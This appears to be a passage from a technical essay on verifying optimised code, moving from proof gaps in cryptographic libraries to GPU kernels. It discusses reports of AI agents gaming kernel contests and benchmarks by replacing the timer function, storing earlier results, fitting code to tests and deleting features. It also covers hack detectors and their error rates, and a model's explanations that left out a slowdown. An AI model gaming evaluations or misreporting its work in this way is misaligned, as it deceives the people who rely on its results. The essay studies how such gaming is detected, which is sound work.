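A completed proof would have exposed the wrong constant, because the code and the specification disagreed. But the build settings made the proof tool accept the module without checking it. The tool also accepted, without checking, a statement in another module that every number in a list of 12-bit numbers fits in one bit. The project's status page listed both modules as verified. Running the specification on zero, with any of the other four values of d, would also have revealed the wrong constant.

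Bhargavan's article appeared on 12 February 2026, and Symbolic Software published these specification and proof errors later that day. The article stresses that libcrux is a pre-release library and that the guarantees extend only to verified modules, in which "no bugs have been found". That could still be true of the code that users run, but nobody had finished verifying it in the places Symbolic Software examined. GitHub's advisory *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), dated the same day, lists fixes for other flaws and credits Kobeissi with two of the reports. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Symbolic Software sells audits and is a party to the dispute, but anyone can check its main examples by hand.

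Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified library. The projects differed in how they managed these failures, including whether they documented the limits and ran the proofs automatically. AWS states that only some of its algorithms have proofs, and only on certain platforms. mlkem-native's documentation lists ways its own proofs could mislead, including a possible mismatch between its formal model of the hardware and the real system.

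Code that gives the right answer can still leak a secret. If a routine takes longer when a secret bit is 1, an attacker who can time it may learn that bit. Cryptographers therefore write code that runs the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. A compiler can undo this by turning such code into a branch, and Bhargavan acknowledges that libcrux has no proof that this won't happen. A proof that two programs return the same result wouldn't rule it out. A separate proof covers the timing of mlkem-native's assembly at the machine-code level, but the project's C code relies on careful coding and on tests with several compilers and settings.

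### From cryptography to GPU kernels

With CryptOpt and SLOTHY, people keep a version of the code they can read, a program searches for a faster one, and a separate check compares the two. This approach could suit kernels too, and RACER and Volta already make this comparison for some kernels.

Cryptography makes the comparison easier because it uses whole numbers, so CryptOpt's checker can reorder the terms of a sum without changing the result. A kernel checker that reorders terms has to ignore rounding or bound it separately. CryptOpt's routines also run on a single thread and have no branches, while a kernel needs a further argument that its threads don't race. That can be hard to show, and even PyTorch's developers were unsure which asynchronous copies needed a fence.

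The hardware's documentation also limits what a proof can cover. AWS could build its proofs on formal models of Arm and x86 machine code because the manufacturers publish detailed manuals. NVIDIA documents PTX in detail but not the machine code below it, so a proof about a kernel normally covers only the PTX, and the kernel's users have to trust `ptxas` to translate it correctly. Fiat Cryptography's users had to trust a C compiler in the same way, and gcc's mistake with P-256 shows that the risk is real.

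Many kernels would have short specifications. Softmax and multiplication modulo a prime each take one line. The ML-KEM standard is longer, and two formulas in libcrux's formal version of it were wrong. The specification for a fused kernel that performs a dozen steps in mixed number formats could contain similar errors.

Cryptographic code and GPU kernels differ most in how long they last. Curve25519 dates from 2006, and libraries still need the same multiplication, so an expert can spend weeks on a proof and expect it to protect billions of connections. A kernel for one model on one GPU may be out of date within months. Hand-guided proofs of finished code, like those for s2n-bignum, therefore suit only the most heavily used kernels. Fiat Cryptography's approach is more promising, since a single proved template could cover many tile sizes and shapes. Another way to reuse the work is equivalence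 checking, which *Proving Faster Implementations Faster* uses to carry the proof of one ML-KEM routine over to versions with different optimisations or for different processors.

Cryptographers have also given up little speed for their proofs in the best cases, whereas Costa and colleagues lost most of theirs on matrix multiplication when they required a proof. One likely reason is that Kuepper and colleagues designed their search and their checker together, so CryptOpt makes only the kinds of changes the checker can verify. Costa and colleagues' model could write any PTX, and the verifier was not designed for it. Limiting a model to changes that a checker can verify, as Exo limits human programmers, might narrow the gap, but it would exclude some of the tricks that made the unrestricted PTX fast.

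## Can an AI inspect or explain the code on our behalf?

Many kernels will be used without a proof like those for cryptographic code. A language model can read such a kernel in seconds, so people could ask it to inspect the code and give a verdict, or to explain the code so that they can judge it themselves. A verdict is of little use unless people know how often the model is wrong, whereas they can sometimes check an explanation directly.

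### KernelGuard's rules and its judge

*KernelBot* is a platform for kernel-writing contests that publishes every entry when a contest ends. Its evaluation code is also public, so an agent can search it for weaknesses. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* that some entries manipulated the timer and others scored times that no hardware could reach.

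KernelGuard examines entries in three ways. First, fixed rules, initially written by experts, look for known tricks. For example, a rule might flag code that replaces `elapsed_time`, the function a harness uses to read the GPU's timer. A second check rejects run times faster than the hardware allows. Finally, a language model with tools looks for cheating that the rules don't cover. When it finds a trick with high confidence, the finding becomes a new fixed rule, which a person can read and which takes almost no compute to run. Anyone can install a rule-based detector of the same name from PyPI's *KernelGuard* page.

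Baslak and colleagues followed three AMD contests with 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Hacks made up 3.45% of submissions (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard was switched on and 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards.

A ninefold fall is a good result for a live contest, where entrants can change their methods in response. But contests change as they go on, and there was no parallel contest without KernelGuard to show how much of the fall it caused. Some entrants may have stopped cheating, while others may have found tricks that KernelGuard doesn't recognise. If the counts depend on KernelGuard's own verdicts, they leave out those tricks.

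### Verdicts by majority vote

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark in which models speed up real codebases, not GPU kernels in particular. A model's patch succeeds if it keeps the code correct and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025) added a detector for patches that game the tests. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short list of criteria, then asks several times whether the model's patch is a hack. The majority answer is the verdict, and the share of votes for it is the confidence, so four votes out of five would give 0.8.

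On average, the detector classed 30% of attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, and up to 30% for o3. The models stored earlier results, fitted their code to the test data and deleted features. Fewer hacks passed as Shetty and Jain raised the required speedup, so most were crude. A speed requirement would help less with kernels, where a hack that skips the work can easily run faster than any code that does the work.

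Taking a majority vote among a model's answers removes only some errors. If each answer were right 80% of the time and the answers were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But the answers all come from one model given the same files, so the same mistake about an index may appear in all five and be reported with full confidence.

After correcting the baseline and adding hidden tests, *KernelBench-Verified* used two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to audit kernels. Each judge saw the PyTorch reference, the kernel's source, and the measured speed and memory use, and had to decide whether the kernel performed every operation and was correct for arbitrary inputs. The audit led to six confirmed hacks that the other checks had missed, so inspection can add to testing. However, both judges were also among the seven models that the benchmark tested, and a model may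 overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

Whether code counts as a hack can also depend on the definition. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, using run-time checks and a model that analysed the source. The largest group, 259 kernels, calculated in a lower precision than the task required and then converted the result back. A reader can see the conversion in the source, but it is a fault only because the task specified the precision. Another 134 replaced functions such as the one that reads the timer, which is cheating under any specification.

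### Errors in both directions

An inspector can accept a hack or reject legitimate code. Neither the KernelGuard nor the GSO percentages show how often either happens. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of flagged patches by hand and used the results to tune their detector. This helps reduce false alarms, but it doesn't reveal the hacks the detector missed, because those weren't flagged.

False alarms matter more as hacks become rarer. Suppose a detector catches every hack but also flags 1% of honest submissions. If 18% of submissions are hacks, as in GSO's average, about 96% of flagged submissions are hacks. At the 0.37% rate measured after KernelGuard was introduced, the same detector would flag about 408 honest submissions along with the 152 hacks. Only 27% of flagged submissions would then be hacks, so a contest that disqualified every flagged entry would mostly disqualify honest ones.

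The blog post *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes a false alarm in a public challenge run by METR. Entrants write a fast Triton kernel for a kind of running total, and Claude reviews it for cheating. The blogger added `num_stages=2`, a standard Triton setting that helps a kernel fetch data before it needs it. The kernel passed the tests, and Claude called it legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking, but the system then rejected it for reward hacking. The kernel was also slightly slower than the blogger's baseline, processing about 423,000 numbers per second compared with roughly 430,000.

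The review and the verdict contradict each other, so the fault may lie in the program that turned the review into a verdict rather than in the model's reading of the code. A single case can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that a detector's error rate has to include errors from every part of the system.

Missed hacks are harder to count. If 1 in 1,000 accepted kernels were a hack, people would have to examine about 3,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testers could evaluate the detector with less work by mixing known hacks with legitimate kernels and counting its mistakes on both, but the result would apply only to the kinds of hack they had thought of.

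A model that judges source code also needs access to the source. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, checks at run time that the measured work comes from the submitted kernel, but leaves opaque precompiled binaries, the least readable submissions, to policy and manual review. KernelFalcon, PyTorch's system of kernel-writing agents, goes further: it accepts results from the compiler, a comparison with the PyTorch reference and runs on a GPU, but not a model's judgement.

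### From a fluent account to a program

Explanations can be wrong too, including those written by the model that wrote the code, like the false comment about bounds in the robust-kbench kernel. A small example shows why such mistakes are easy to believe. Each thread t runs this line:

```
y[t ^ 1] = x[t];
```

The `^ 1` flips the last bit of t, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 2. The kernel therefore swaps neighbours within pairs, turning 10, 20, 30, 40 into 20, 10, 40, 30. A model might give the plausible but wrong explanation that each thread moves its number to the neighbouring position, shifting the whole list by one place.

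Comparing the model's explanation with an expert's might not reveal the mistake, because "shifts neighbouring numbers" and "swaps neighbouring numbers" differ by one word. A better test is to have someone write a program from the explanation alone and compare it with the original. The model can also write that program itself:

```
for p in range(n // 2):
    y[2*p]     = x[2*p + 1]
    y[2*p + 1] = x[2*p]
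```

Turning low-level code into a clearer program like this is called lifting, or verified lifting if a tool then proves that the two programs agree. For four numbers, a checker that runs both programs on the symbols x₀ to x₃ in place of actual values finds that each puts x₁, x₀, x₃ and x₂ into y, in that order. If the model had written a program that shifts the list, the checker would reject it because it puts x₁ in the third place, where the kernel puts x₃.

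The comparison can also expose an assumption that the prose left out. Given a five-number list and five threads, the kernel's last thread writes to `y[5]`, just past the end of the list, while the lifted program's loop handles two pairs and stops. A checker that tracks every write would report the difference. The lifted program therefore describes the kernel correctly only for lists of even length.

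AlphaDev's team did something similar by hand when they translated its assembly into C++. For GPU code, a tool such as RACER could compare the original kernel with one compiled from the lifted program, within its usual limits on sizes and rounding.

Lifting can also help when there is no suitable reference. A lifted version of the NeoX kernel that vLLM misused would have shown plainly which numbers the kernel paired. Someone who knew the GPT-J rule could then have spotted the error without a second kernel to compare it with.

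A lifted program can be correct without being helpful. A model could copy `y[t ^ 1] = x[t]` into a Python loop and pass the check without making the code any clearer. Lifting also removes the tiling and thread assignments that made the kernel fast, so the lifted program can show what the kernel computes but not why it is fast.

### Explanations that make predictions

An explanation can be checked without lifting the whole kernel if it makes a claim that could turn out to be false. One such claim is an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. FlashAttention's softmax, for example, keeps the largest number so far, m, and a running total, s. A useful explanation would state that after k numbers

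$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{x_i - m}$$

When the next number x arrives, the kernel updates both values:

$$m' = \max(m, x), \qquad s' = s\,e^{m-m'} + e^{x-m'}$$

The factor $e^{m-m'}$ changes every earlier term from $e^{x_i-m}$ to $e^{x_i-m'}$, and the last term adds the new number. So if the invariant held before the update, it holds afterwards. It also holds after the first number, when m is that number and s is 1, which completes the proof.

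A kernel that leaves out the factor gets a total of 2 for the numbers 2 followed by 5, instead of about 1.05. If the 5 comes first, m never changes and the total is right, so a few tests might miss the fault. A checker would reject the invariant for this kernel because one step doesn't preserve it. But any checker would also accept true claims that don't help the reader understand softmax, such as "The thread number is never negative."

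An explanation of why code is fast can imply a specific profiler reading, which lets us check it. For example, if a model attributes a speedup to fusing the three operations in PyTorch's sigmoid example, the kernel should read and write a total of four full tensors instead of eight. If the profiler shows almost as much memory traffic as before, the explanation is wrong, even if the kernel is faster.

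Another test is to undo one optimisation and see whether the kernel slows down as predicted. Undoing an optimisation can have side effects, such as freeing registers that other parts of the kernel then use, so a small mismatch between the predicted and measured slowdown doesn't refute an explanation. Simple arithmetic can sometimes cast doubt on an explanation before anyone runs this test, as it did with the claim in *KernelBench-Verified* that fusion explained its main bf16 speedup.

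### Who approves the code

In November 2026 Together AI, a company that runs open models for its customers, introduced Together Compiler, which uses AI agents to rewrite kernels. The company's *Polymorphic Inference* presents this as a way to keep its service tuned as models, traffic and chips change. Its *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports that, for a small Llama model on a B200, the generated code produced 2,118 tokens per second, compared with 1,649 for the company's earlier hand-written code.

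Cross (2026) reports in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* that engineers must approve every change the agents make before it reaches production, however well it did in tests. Cross adds that the company hasn't published how the review works. An engineer could be studying each kernel line by line, or looking at a page of test results and clicking a button.

Together AI aims to offer faster service within 24 hours of a new model's release, which leaves engineers little time to study the code. One run can evaluate hundreds of candidate kernels. Engineers don't have to read the rejected ones, but a winning kernel for a recent chip can still be long and difficult.

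Martínez and Sorensen kept human review even for kernels with proofs, while the University of Washington team won a contest without reading its kernels' code.

An engineer who reads the source for a few minutes can usually see whether the kernel stores results between calls, treats one size specially, changes the timer or converts numbers to a lower precision. Even these checks take much longer if the agent has delivered PTX. The engineer may also know things that the checkers lack, such as which model the kernel is for and which shapes customers will send. Reading is much less likely to reveal a missing fence before an asynchronous copy or a shortage of registers at an untested setting, so for these faults the engineer's approval is no more reliable than the tests and tools that support it.

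An engineer short of time will be tempted to rely on the model's explanation, which could direct them to the line that matters or away from it. In Gallego's cryptographic task, Opus 4.7 wrote ten rounds of explanations without mentioning the setting at which its kernel became three times slower. GSO's detector gives a reason with each verdict, but the published hack rates don't show whether those reasons help people find faults.

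An experiment could test whether AI explanations help engineers review kernels. Engineers would review a mix of correct kernels and kernels with known faults. Some would get only the code and test results, while others would also get an explanation, which would sometimes be wrong. The experiment would have to record faults found, correct kernels rejected and time spent, because an explanation could make reviewers faster and more confident even if they found fewer faults.
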